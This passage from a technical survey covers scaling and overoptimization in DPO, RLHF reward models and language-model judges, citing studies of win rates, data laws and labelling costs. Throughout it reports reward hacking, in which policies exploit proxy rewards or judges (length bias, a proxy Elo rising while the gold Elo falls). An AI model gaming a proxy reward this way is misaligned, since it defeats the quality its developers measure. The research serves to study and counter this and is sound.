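Developers also lack an easy way to tell during training when performance has peaked. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between the win rate and either the training loss or the accuracy with which the model ranked preference pairs. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, found that stopping at the lowest validation loss does not select the best checkpoint, and that higher validation losses accompanied better win rates. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, which studies the probability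 the model assigns to responses in the dataset and reports indicators that reliably signal declining performance.

### Length

In earlier work, DPO models wrote longer and longer responses as training went on, even after their true win rate stopped improving. DPO amplifies human raters' mild preference for length. To measure this, Rafailov and colleagues sampled responses from each trained model and regressed DPO's implicit reward, log(π/π_ref), on response length in tokens. The R² of this regression is the share of the variation in implicit reward that length alone accounts for.

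R² was much higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and at every size it was higher under small KL budgets. Rafailov and colleagues hypothesize that a policy with limited capacity, whether because the model is small or because the KL budget is, relies more on simple features of the data such as length.

They then trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a correction for length. Its win rate was higher after adjusting for length, but it still overoptimized, perhaps even more than before, and at small KL budgets it did worse than the model trained with the ordinary loss. This fits the regression results, in which length explains the most at small budgets, while overoptimization is worst at large ones. Length is therefore at most one of the features that DPO exploits.

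*LookAlike* (2025) describes a similar drift in another task, writing plausible wrong answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions. Over three epochs of DPO, the model's errors became wordier and less like those written by people. Alternating DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on examples remedied this.

### Why a method without a proxy overoptimizes

DPO trains only on a fixed set of responses, and any probability the policy takes away from that set must move to responses outside it. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the loss does too little to control which of those responses gain probability.

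In their smallest example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The data contain two comparisons between A and B, with each winning once, and no comparisons involving C. The loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, and it is lowest when the two are equally likely. A policy that gives A and B 50 percent each reaches this minimum, but so does one that gives them 1 percent each and C 98 percent. Real prompts have far more possible responses than comparisons, so many policies can share the lowest loss, including some that mostly produce responses no one has judged.

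This argument shows that the loss permits such policies, but not that training finds them. To test this, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a toy problem with three choices at each step, first to imitate three example sequences and then on a single preference pair. Under all three losses, the network moved a substantial share of its probability to sequences outside the data, with similar trends at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Repeated DPO runs varied a good deal. They used only one pair, far fewer than any real dataset has, to exaggerate the effect.

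Practitioners often worry when the probability of the preferred responses falls during DPO. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the starting policy has usually been fine-tuned on those responses, so their probability has to drop as the policy moves away from that starting point. When they plotted win rates against the size of this drop, they got the same hump, with win rates rising at first and then declining as the drop grew larger.

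They give a second explanation, in which the model's score for each token estimates how good the rest of the response can be. The estimate is a soft maximum over possible continuations, including ones absent from the data. If the starting policy assigns equal probability to two continuations with values 1 and 0, the estimate is 0.62 with β = 1 and 0.93 with β = 0.1. A single overrated continuation can therefore dominate the estimate when β is small, which would explain why large KL budgets do worst. This is an interpretation, and the experiments do not test it in isolation.

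Barla and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of pessimism. DPO implicitly estimates a reward from limited data and then optimizes the estimate as if it were exact. Its theoretical guarantees therefore require data that cover every response any policy might favour, while a method that discounts uncertain rewards needs data that cover only the responses a good policy would write. Their method trains several small DPO-style models on separate parts of the data and, at each token, uses the lowest probability that any of them assigns, much as Coste and colleagues took the minimum over an ensemble of reward models. With a large enough ensemble, its win rate rose and then held steady. Too many members hurt the 7-billion-parameter models, since each member then learns from less data.

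Another remedy is a stronger penalty. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, whereas the χ² penalty in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) averages the ratio itself. A response that has become 100 times more likely contributes 4.6 to the KL average and 100 to the χ² average. Barla and colleagues compared the χ² method with their own, using responses from many different models. The best win rates against the starting model were 70.7 percent for the χ² method and 76.1 percent for theirs on Llama, and 82.8 and 87.2 percent on Mistral. All the runs used a single seed.

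### Other models, repeated rounds and online variants

Rafailov and colleagues saw the same trends for DPO and SLiC with Google's Gemma2-2b on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Barla and colleagues extended the range to 34 billion parameters, about five times the largest Pythia model in the original study. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and Yi-34B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by GPT-4. For all four models, DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply. This confirms the rise and fall in larger models, but they did not fit a curve to the results, so they did not test the formula at that size.

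The peak can come much later than a quarter of an epoch. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same TL;DR task as Rafailov and colleagues, and places the range prone to overoptimization at two epochs or more. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) applied DPO to forecasting, with preferences based partly on actual outcomes, and the accuracy of its two 14-billion-parameter models levelled off only at the fourth and fifth epochs. All three studies trained low-rank adapters, a small set of added parameters, and left the original network frozen. That may slow the drift, though the models and learning rates differ too. Either way, developers cannot assume that the 25 percent figure holds in another set-up.

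*RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested the formula on Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B. Its method compares the average log-probability per token of the preferred and rejected responses and stops training on a pair once the difference exceeds a target γ. Across six values of γ from 0 to 1, win rates rose and then fell on both models. For d, the paper replaced the square root of KL divergence with the mean difference during training, and it reports that the formula still describes the win rates accurately. The mean difference is convenient for monitoring because it needs no reference model, but the result weakens the case for the formula as a law about KL divergence. If the formula fits equally well with another variable, it may simply be flexible enough to fit most curves with one hump.

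Performance can also rise and then fall when DPO is repeated in rounds, with each round building on the last. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), the win rate of Llama3.2-3B under repeated DPO peaked in the second round and dropped in the third. Averaging the parameters of models from different rounds reduced the drop. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used preferences from simulated stakeholders to train Qwen3-8B to endorse users' actions less readily. The endorsement rate kept falling as the whole procedure was repeated over three epochs. The paper attributes this to overoptimization, since the aim was to endorse users about as often as a reasonable person would. This explanation is a suspicion about one model, and the paper did not measure a peak.

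Online variants sample from the current policy during training, so they can apply the KL penalty to its latest outputs. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites evidence that both online and offline methods overoptimize, and hypothesizes that offline methods are more susceptible because they compute the penalty only on old responses. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) offers some support from the TL;DR task with the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models, where a method that penalized KL divergence on fresh samples ended with a much lower divergence and a higher win rate than DPO. These results show that online data help keep the policy close to its starting point, but quality could still rise and then fall if the penalty were weak enough to let the policy move further.

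## What more preference data, prompts and RLHF compute buy

Developers can spend a post-training budget on more preference comparisons, more prompts, more sampled responses to each prompt or larger models. Aouad and colleagues supplied the formula for the number of comparisons that Gao and colleagues lacked. Let M be the number of comparisons that the reward model learns from, and let K be the KL budget, the furthest the policy may move from its starting point. The best achievable gain in gold reward then grows in proportion to

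√min(log M, K)

so the smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Most other researchers who study these choices fit no formula. They increase one input at a time and record where performance stops improving.

### Why the gain depends on log M

Aouad and colleagues model post-training as picking one response from many. Each response has a gold reward R, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response is admissible (a candidate answer) with probability p. An annotator compares M pairs, which the developer picks without knowing the rewards. The starting policy also has no information about the rewards, so its average reward is μ. The gain Δ is the amount by which the trained policy's average reward exceeds μ.

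A small KL budget limits the gain even for a policy with perfect information. The proof starts from a general inequality: for any quantity f, the average of f under the trained policy is at most the KL divergence between the two policies plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the starting policy. Aouad and colleagues put f = t(R − μ), where t is any positive number. Under the starting policy, R is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution, for which the average of exp(f) is exp(t²σ²/2). The inequality becomes tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

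Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

A small dataset limits the gain even for a policy that may move as far as it likes. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which at most 2pM on average are admissible for a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so picking one of those earns μ on average. The policy therefore can't beat the highest reward among the admissible responses in the data. A calculation like the previous one, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, limits the gain to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Together the two limits are

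Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The logarithm appears because the highest of many normal draws rises very slowly as the number of draws grows. With σ = 1 and an invented p of 0.01, the data limit is about 2.3 for 600 comparisons and 4.2 for 300,000. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, would raise it only to 5.5.

Aouad and colleagues also constructed a dataset that lets a policy come close to the upper limit. They compare every pair among √(2M) responses, which reveals the full ranking of that group, and the policy picks the best of as many of them as K allows. For large M and K, the resulting gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. The construction also works with noisy labels, because the share of comparisons each response wins still recovers the ranking once the group is large enough.

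Part of this result had appeared earlier in experiments. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's models with PPO and found that the reward rose roughly linearly with √K. Their explanation was that a small change in the policy changes the reward in proportion to the size of the change, but changes the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. They guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward at any given divergence, and in Aouad and colleagues' model σ√(2K) is such a limit.

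The advice for developers is to increase the KL divergence K in step with log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. In best-of-n, where the divergence is about log n − 1, that means drawing ten times as many samples.

Aouad and colleagues' proof doesn't support their claim that a larger K risks overoptimization. In their construction, the proxy reward of a response is its expected gold reward given the data. Such a proxy is right on average, so optimizing harder against it never lowers the gold reward, and raising K beyond log(pM) just doesn't help. Real proxies have systematic errors, and the evidence that a large K does harm comes from experiments such as those of Gao and colleagues.

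### The test with up to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues trained Qwen3 proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on comparisons labeled by a gold reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. The prompts came from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots. For each of 1,000 prompts, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses, which they grouped into 300 pairs. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers all 1,000.

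They then took 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, ran best-of-n for n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached. They fitted a + b·f(M) to ten such peaks, using four choices of f. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, R² was 0.992 for √log M, 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M.

This rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it is weak evidence for choosing between log M and √log M. Log M only doubles over the tested range, from 6.4 to 12.6, and a square root is nearly a straight line over that range. Curves of the two forms drawn through the same end points differ by at most about 4 percent of the total rise. With clean labels and the two larger proxies, statistical tests did favour √log M over log M, though R² fell to 0.972 for the largest. The choice matters for forecasts far beyond the data.

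Noisy labels make it even harder to tell whether log M or √log M fits better. Aouad and colleagues sampled labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6 percent of them. Log M then fitted slightly better for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy (0.954 against 0.951 with best-of-n), while √log M fitted slightly better for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy (0.963 against 0.957). The 97 to 99 percent fit quoted in their abstract covers only the runs with clean labels. They suspect that noisy data need more comparisons before the predicted shape emerges.

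Training length also varied with the amount of data. Each proxy passed through its comparisons once, in batches of 600, so the smallest dataset allowed one parameter update and the largest allowed 500. Some of the early rise may come from longer training rather than the added comparisons. Gao and colleagues had checked for this by repeating passes over a small dataset, but Aouad and colleagues report no such check.

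The experiment also involved no trained policy or human labels. Besides best-of-n, Aouad and colleagues used exponential tilting, which reweights the 8,192 sampled responses by proxy reward as the ideal KL-penalized policy would. PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so its KL budget would probably have to exceed log M. They fitted the height of the peak rather than the K at which it occurs, so the advice on choosing K rests mainly on the theory.

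The theory assumes that rewards are normally distributed, which is only roughly true. On the four prompts examined, gold rewards had a longer tail below the average than above it. The law still fits well, which suggests that it doesn't depend much on the exact distribution.

### Prompts, samples and model size in RLHF

In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI trained policies with 9, 32 and about 200 billion parameters. They trained one reward model on both human preferences for chat and right-or-wrong labels for mathematics and code, and measured results by benchmark scores instead of a gold reward.

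Before RLHF, their 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7 over five benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. PPO raised the average as follows:

| Reward model | 4 responses per prompt | 16 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |

Quadrupling the number of responses per prompt added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and only 0.1 with the larger one. Switching from the smaller to the larger reward model added 1.2 points at four responses per prompt. Most of the improvement from increasing responses from 1 to 16 came between 1 and 4. Compute rose with the number of responses, since Hou and colleagues increased the batch size in proportion to keep the number of updates constant. The choice of algorithm made little difference, with GRPO and PPO averages never more than 0.3 points apart.

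On AlignBench, which tests open-ended requests in Chinese, the smaller reward model gave better results, and increasing the responses per prompt to 16 lowered the score significantly. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model fits the noise in human preferences. That is a guess, but it would explain why the larger model helped on questions with a correct answer and not on open-ended requests.

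More prompts for the policy brought little improvement. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 and followed the policy through training. The reward rose steadily, while scores on mathematics and coding improved quickly at first and then almost stopped improving. This plateau resembles the flat part of Gao and colleagues' curves, but without a gold reward one can't tell whether the reward model's errors or the policy's own limits caused it. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10 percent to 20 or 50 percent noticeably lowered performance, which the paper attributes to a shortage of good prompts.

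In theory, new prompts help more than extra responses when both take the same compute. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives this from a bound on sampling error. In practice a new prompt takes more compute, because the model has to process it before answering, while extra responses reuse that work. With this difference included, the best number of responses per prompt grows as the 2/3 power of the compute needed to process a prompt relative to the compute needed to write a response. If the compute to process a prompt rises eightfold and the compute per response stays the same, the best number of responses per prompt rises fourfold.

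Returns also shrank as the policy grew. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain from RLHF on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4 percent for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 percent for the 200-billion-parameter one. Hou and colleagues saw the same decline with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, which suggests that the reward model being smaller than the policy was not the only cause. A stronger policy also starts from a higher score and has less to gain, as Gao and colleagues' larger policy did.

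Bai and colleagues proposed forecasting a large policy's reward from a small one's, because their plots of reward against √K gave roughly parallel lines for policies of different sizes. If the lines are parallel, one can train a small policy, measure the slope, and add the gain to the large policy's untrained score. Hou and colleagues found that benchmark gains shrank as policies grew. This casts doubt on the method but doesn't refute it, because a benchmark score is not a reward and they did not compare policies at equal KL divergence. Still, a developer who assumed that a 9-billion-parameter policy's benchmark gain would carry over to 200 billion parameters would have forecast more than twice the gain that Hou and colleagues observed.

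Adding training data for the reward model gave steadier returns. Hou and colleagues used 11,000 mathematics questions and tested how well a reward model picked the best of up to 64 answers. They could enlarge the dataset by adding questions or by adding solutions per question. For example, a dataset of 55,000 examples could contain 5 solutions to each of the 11,000 questions or 40 solutions to each of an eighth of them. At equal size, the dataset with more questions gave better performance, and performance rose almost linearly as they added questions. Aouad and colleagues also increased M by adding prompts, so the scaling might be worse for a developer who keeps collecting comparisons on the same prompts.

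However, Hou and colleagues saw considerably larger gains when the reward model only selected the best of several answers than when they trained the policy on as many samples. Improvements in the reward model therefore don't carry over fully to the policy, and best-of-n studies may overstate how much additional data helps in training.

### From crowdworkers to 15 million forum votes

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) was Anthropic's first study of how preference models, its term for reward models, scale with size. Models trained on ranked preferences did much better than models trained by imitation, and often improved more as they grew. The paper also introduced preference-model pretraining, which trains a model on large public datasets of ranked answers before training it on a small set of human comparisons.

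Bai and colleagues trained preference models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on about 140,000 comparisons by crowdworkers. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of both dataset size and model size. On some other data, including an earlier set of human judgements of summaries, the trends followed no simple curve. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers trained reward models of several sizes on weekly batches of human annotations, and accuracy was still rising when they had used all their data.

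Bai and colleagues' labels were noisy, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time. The comparisons also got harder as the assistants improved. The final preference model was 74 percent accurate on pairs from the initial model, 70 percent on pairs selected by best-of-n, and 67 percent on pairs from RLHF models. More data from weaker assistants can't fix this drop, because the preference model has to separate two good answers and has seen few such pairs.

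Bai and colleagues therefore kept collecting comparisons from their latest policies. To separate the value of fresh data from the value of more data, they trained two 52-billion-parameter policies using reward models that had each learned from about 44,000 comparisons. One set of comparisons came entirely from the initial model, and the other came in equal parts from the initial model, best-of-n policies and RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data. A formula that depends only on the number of comparisons, M, can't represent this gain, since M was the same in both runs. Gao and colleagues later derived a benefit of this kind from their law but did not test it.

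In *WorldPM* (2025), Wang, Lin and colleagues, mostly at Alibaba, pretrained preference models at a much larger scale. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The answers in each pair responded to the same question but had received different net votes. In an initial comparison using 800,000 pairs from each forum, StackExchange clearly beat Reddit and Quora. Even a model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board did almost as well on general preferences.

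They then measured the loss on 12 test sets of three kinds, and the results differed sharply:

- On adversarial tests, where one of the two answers contains an inserted error or misses the question, loss fell as a power law with more data at every model size.
- On tests with a correct answer, such as code and mathematics, the outcome depended on model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved weakly on two and got worse on harder ones. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout.
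- On tests of subjective preference, loss soon stopped falling or even rose at every size, and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models did about equally well.

Wang and colleagues suspected a conflict of style. Early in training, their models relied heavily on length, with 82 percent accuracy on pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer and 57 percent on the rest. Accuracy on the second group then rose slowly with the logarithm of the data, and the models came to depend less on length, so a rater who likes long answers will disagree with them more often as they improve.

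When Wang and colleagues corrected the scores for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did beat the 7-billion-parameter one on most subjective tests, but more data still didn't help. The correction made almost no difference on HelpSteer2, a set of careful annotations by trained raters, so style can't be the whole explanation there. The forum votes may reflect different preferences from the raters', and 15 million votes on what programmers find useful won't necessarily teach a model what a chatbot's users want.

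The point at which more data stopped helping also depended on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues used the 72-billion-parameter preference model to pick the best of 256 answers from a smaller chatbot, then scored the picks on two benchmarks where a language model acts as judge. Results peaked after 0.6 million preference pairs on Alpaca Eval, which favours long answers, but improved until about 10 million on Arena Hard, which favours concise ones.

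The forum votes were more useful for pretraining models before fine-tuning them on human preferences. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter models on three sets of comparisons, with and without pretraining on the votes. Pretraining raised accuracy on one set of coding problems from 70.5 to 78.8 percent with 7,000 comparisons, from 75.0 to 79.5 percent with 100,000, and from 82.3 to 82.4 percent with 800,000. Accuracy in predicting the choices of Chatbot Arena users rose by only 1 to 2 points in each case. The votes can thus substitute for comparisons when those are scarce, but they add almost nothing once a developer has hundreds of thousands of good comparisons.

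Other teams also report that the benefit of a larger reward model depends on the difficulty of the test. In *AceMath* (2024), more data improved reward models of all sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on school mathematics. On college-level problems, it improved the models of 14 and 32 billion parameters but barely helped those of 0.5 and 1.5 billion. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese preference data, reward models grew more accurate with size, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and with more preference pairs. But in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether a reward model can predict particular users' preferences, a 7-billion-parameter InternLM reward model beat the 20-billion-parameter version in all three domains. There are too few sizes here to locate a threshold, but the pattern fits Hou and colleagues' finding that size helps much more when an answer can be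 wrong than when people only differ in their preferences.

### What human comparisons cost

None of the curves so far includes the price of a label. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30, based on an earlier project's spending on crowdworkers, and that a comparison written by one model and labelled by another costs 1 to 2 cents. They fine-tuned Olmo, Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, first by imitating the preferred responses and then with DPO, and compared the models at equal spending.

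For helpfulness, most of the gain from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars, enough for tens of thousands of pairs. More pairs added little, and Olmo's win rate fell at $1,000. The same $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons, and models trained on these stayed close to their untrained level. Human comparisons from HelpSteer3 caught up only at 10,000 examples, or $13,000, where they beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. For summarization, human comparisons never caught up with synthetic data.

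The summarization runs with Qwen have the most detailed curve. The untrained model won 41 percent of comparisons with the reference summaries. It won 20 percent after training on 230 human comparisons, 31 percent after 3,000, 52 percent after 10,000 and 53 percent after 12,000. This curve does not follow √log M. The win rate rose 11 points between 230 and 3,000 comparisons and 21 points between 3,000 and 10,000, while √log M rises by 0.50 over the first range and only 0.21 over the second. The comparison is loose, because a win rate is not a gold reward and the model was also recovering from early damage. Still, it suggests that the law applies after the reward signal has become reliable and not at the start of training.

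Banerjee and colleagues probably overstate the advantage of synthetic data. Their judge and the model that labelled the synthetic pairs are both language models, and may share preferences that human raters lack. The judge agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other, but this check covered only 50 comparisons per task. The synthetic conversations were also modelled on the structure of Anthropic's dataset, which supplied the test prompts for helpfulness, while HelpSteer3 is a separate collection.

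Choosing which pairs to label can reduce the number of labels needed. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), algorithms selected the response pairs for annotation, and DPO then needed far fewer pairs for the same performance. Reward models saturated more gradually and needed 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full dataset. Random selection worked well for reward models, probably because they benefit more from varied data than from pairs with a large gap in quality. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward model trained on nearly all the popular open preference datasets at once did not outperform one trained on a curated mixture.

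Developers must also divide a labelling budget between examples to imitate and preference data. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, tested five splits on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The best split did not always carry over from small models to large ones, but the range of splits within a few percent of the best did, which makes small trial runs useful. On most tasks, 55 to 75 percent of all possible splits came within 10 percent of the best. That tolerance is very generous, because Hou and colleagues' model would have counted as near-optimal before any RLHF, when it scored 50.7 against a best of 53.9.

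### Which investment runs out first

| What the developer increases | Range tested | Where gains shrink | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt | 1 to 16, 9B policy | after about 4 | Hou and colleagues |
| Prompts for policy training | over 200,000 | early in the run | Hou and colleagues |
| Forum votes | up to 15 million, 1.5B to 72B | from the start on subjective tests, at 10 million on Arena Hard | Wang and colleagues, *WorldPM* |
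| Comparisons labelled by a gold model | 600 to 300,000, 0.6B to 4B proxies | gradually, with no plateau | Aouad and colleagues |
| Human comparisons | up to 12,000, 7B to 8B policies | still rising at 10,000 | Banerjee and colleagues |

Returns diminish first for sampling compute and last for comparisons. The formula √min(log M, K) offers a reason, which is that once the policy has gained all that a fixed set of comparisons can support, only new comparisons allow further improvement. Hou and colleagues kept each reward model fixed while they added samples and prompts, so they would have reached that limit early. The formula doesn't explain why a larger reward model helped on the same data, because it describes the best possible use of M comparisons, and small reward models presumably fall well short of that.

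The model size at which performance saturates depends on the task. In *WorldPM*, increasing the model from 7 to 72 billion parameters did not improve results on subjective preferences until Wang and colleagues corrected for style. On hard questions with correct answers, the 7-billion-parameter model was too small to benefit from more data. Aouad and colleagues' proxy models are all smaller than 7 billion parameters and learn the consistent preferences of a single gold model, so their smooth curves may be partly due to an easier task. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work. At Banerjee and colleagues' price, 300,000 human comparisons would cost about $390,000.

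## Generative reward models and language-model judges across sizes

Most of the reward models discussed so far read one response and output a number. A generative reward model, also called a language-model judge, writes its verdict as text, usually after comparing two responses, and some write out their reasoning first. Developers can put extra compute into a larger judge or into more writing before each verdict. Studies usually measure the benefit as accuracy on a fixed set of response pairs, but the most accurate judge often doesn't train the best policy.

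### A gold judge, proxy judges and online DPO

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, applied Gao and colleagues' design to creative writing, where no program can check an answer. They started from pairs of Reddit stories written for the same prompt and treated the story with more votes as the better one. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 of these pairs to answer A or B. This gold judge matched the votes on 79 percent of 1,000 held-out pairs. They then used it to relabel about 21,800 other pairs and trained proxy judges of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on those labels.

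Each proxy came in an answer-only version and a reasoning version. The answer-only judges learned by ordinary fine-tuning to output the gold label directly. The reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict and were trained with GRPO, using eight sampled verdicts for each pair. The two versions therefore differ in training method as well as in reasoning. The team also tried to reward consistency by doubling the reward for correct verdicts when the judge was right in both orders of the two stories. But GRPO subtracts the group average and divides by the group's standard deviation, so rewards of 2, 2, 0, 0 have the same effect as 1, 1, 0, 0, and the bonus cancelled out.

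The team then used the proxies to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO. At each of about 460 steps, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and the proxy compared each pair in both orders. The trainer dropped pairs on which the two verdicts contradicted each other and updated the policy on the rest. Every ten steps the team saved a sample of stories for the gold judge to compare. They converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means winning odds of 10 to 1.

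### More accurate judges, worse policies

On the fixed pairs, reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than answer-only judges at every size. GRPO raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge from 60.0 to 83.2 percent, while two methods that imitate written reasoning reached only 60.7 and 64.7 percent. In policy training the order usually reversed. The table gives the highest gold Elo that a policy reached with an answer-only judge, minus the highest it reached with a reasoning judge of the same size:

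| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead at the peak | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges won in seven of the eight settings. Their average lead across all eight was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67 percent of comparisons. The intervals come from resampling the gold judge's verdicts, so they don't measure how much the results would change if the team trained the policies again. The team ran each setting only once.

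The lead grew steadily with policy size when the judge stayed at 4 billion parameters. Under reasoning judges, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. Raychev and colleagues mention that larger policies may find a judge's weak spots sooner, but say they can't establish this from their data. Gao and colleagues did not see this effect when they compared two policy sizes.

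Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, 130 points on average against 60. One 4-billion-parameter policy shows typical overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating by its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings come from separate fits, so only their directions are comparable. At step 460, a policy trained with the same judge before the judge was fine-tuned had a higher gold rating, 542, but at step 450 the fine-tuned judge's policy was still ahead.

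The team then trained policies with snapshots of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, saved every 50 steps during its training. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7 percent at the start to 79.2 percent at step 250 and 82.3 percent at step 300, but the step-250 judge trained a better policy than the step-300 judge. A single reversal between neighbouring snapshots could be chance, but it is consistent with the comparison of the two kinds of judge.

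### Why accuracy on fixed pairs can mislead

The simplest explanation is that the judges' accuracy was measured on human-written stories, while in training they compared stories from a policy that kept changing. Raychev and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning learned from human stories may be less reliable on the policy's stories.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Let Δ be the DPO margin for a pair, with the gold judge's choice counted as the winner. A correct label gives the loss −log σ(βΔ) and a wrong one gives −log σ(−βΔ). The derivatives of the two losses with respect to Δ are −βσ(−βΔ) and βσ(βΔ), and since σ(−βΔ) + σ(βΔ) = 1, they differ by exactly β. In terms of the policy's parameters θ, the wrong label changes the update by

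β∇_θ Δ

The size and direction of that change depend on the pair, so two judges that are each wrong on 20 percent of pairs can push a policy in different directions. Raychev and colleagues derived this result but did not measure how much it contributed to the gap.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes a similar point about policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO. Ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although some do no harm and a few even help training. The paper's accuracy measures, which weight errors by their harm, usually correlated better with the trained model's performance across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

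Ties can also keep a more accurate judge from producing a better policy. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained policies of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. Its judges checked each response against a list of criteria, giving either a true/false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10 for each criterion. With a 20-billion-parameter judge, ratings were less accurate than true/false verdicts in all four settings, yet they produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. GRPO gets no training signal from a question when all eight sampled responses receive the same reward, and ratings separate responses that true/false verdicts leave tied.

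Zhang and colleagues also test the effect of reasoning more cleanly than the creative-writing study does, because they changed only what the judge wrote, not how it was trained. Writing a critique before the verdict made no consistent difference across their 16 comparisons. Judges that gave only a verdict trained the better policy in eight, judges that wrote a critique first did so in seven, and one was a tie. This suggests that the gap in the creative-writing study comes more from the training method than from reasoning, though the tasks differ and Zhang and colleagues used judges without further training.

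Other studies also found that accuracy is an incomplete guide to how well a reward model works in training. *R-Align* (2026) used two judges with similar benchmark scores, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's scores on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark was a strong signal of how well a reward model works in best-of-n. For good RLHF, high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient. The paper advises developers to reuse a high-scoring model's training recipe in their own set-up, not just the model itself.

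Best-of-n selects among responses from a fixed policy, so the judge scores much the same kind of text throughout. This fits Hou and colleagues' finding that a better reward model helped more in best-of-n than in policy training.

### The fitted slopes

Both larger policies and larger judges reached higher gold ratings. To summarize this, Raychev and colleagues fitted

Elo = b₀ + b_P log P + b_R log R

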